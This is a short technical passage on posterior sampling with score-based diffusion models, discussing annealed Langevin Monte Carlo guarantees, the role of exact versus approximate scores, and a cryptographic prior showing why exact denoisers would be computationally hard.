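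*Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (Parulekar, Rout and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the sampling goal instead of restricting the prior to one peak. When the scores are exact and smooth and the measurement loss is smooth and convex, its algorithm quickly produces samples close in KL divergence to the posterior of a slightly noisier prior. The samples are also close to the true posterior in Fisher divergence, which compares the gradients of two log-densities. The Fisher guarantee ensures the right shape within each cluster of outputs but does little to constrain how much probability each cluster receives.

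Moitra and colleagues' fast algorithms require exact scores, and they leave open how score errors would affect the results. Xun and colleagues allow score errors whose average fourth power is small, by keeping the sampler close to states the network was trained on.

The cryptographic prior shows how much the assumption of exact scores can matter. Suppose that only one seed produces a given value of f, and that the exact denoiser is applied at a very low noise level to an input whose last coordinates encode this value and whose first coordinates are all 0. The signs of the first coordinates in its estimate would reveal the seed, so a fast exact denoiser would invert f in a single run. A trained network can be accurate on almost all noisy states of this prior and still fail on that input, because the first coordinates of those states are close to +R or −R, not 0.
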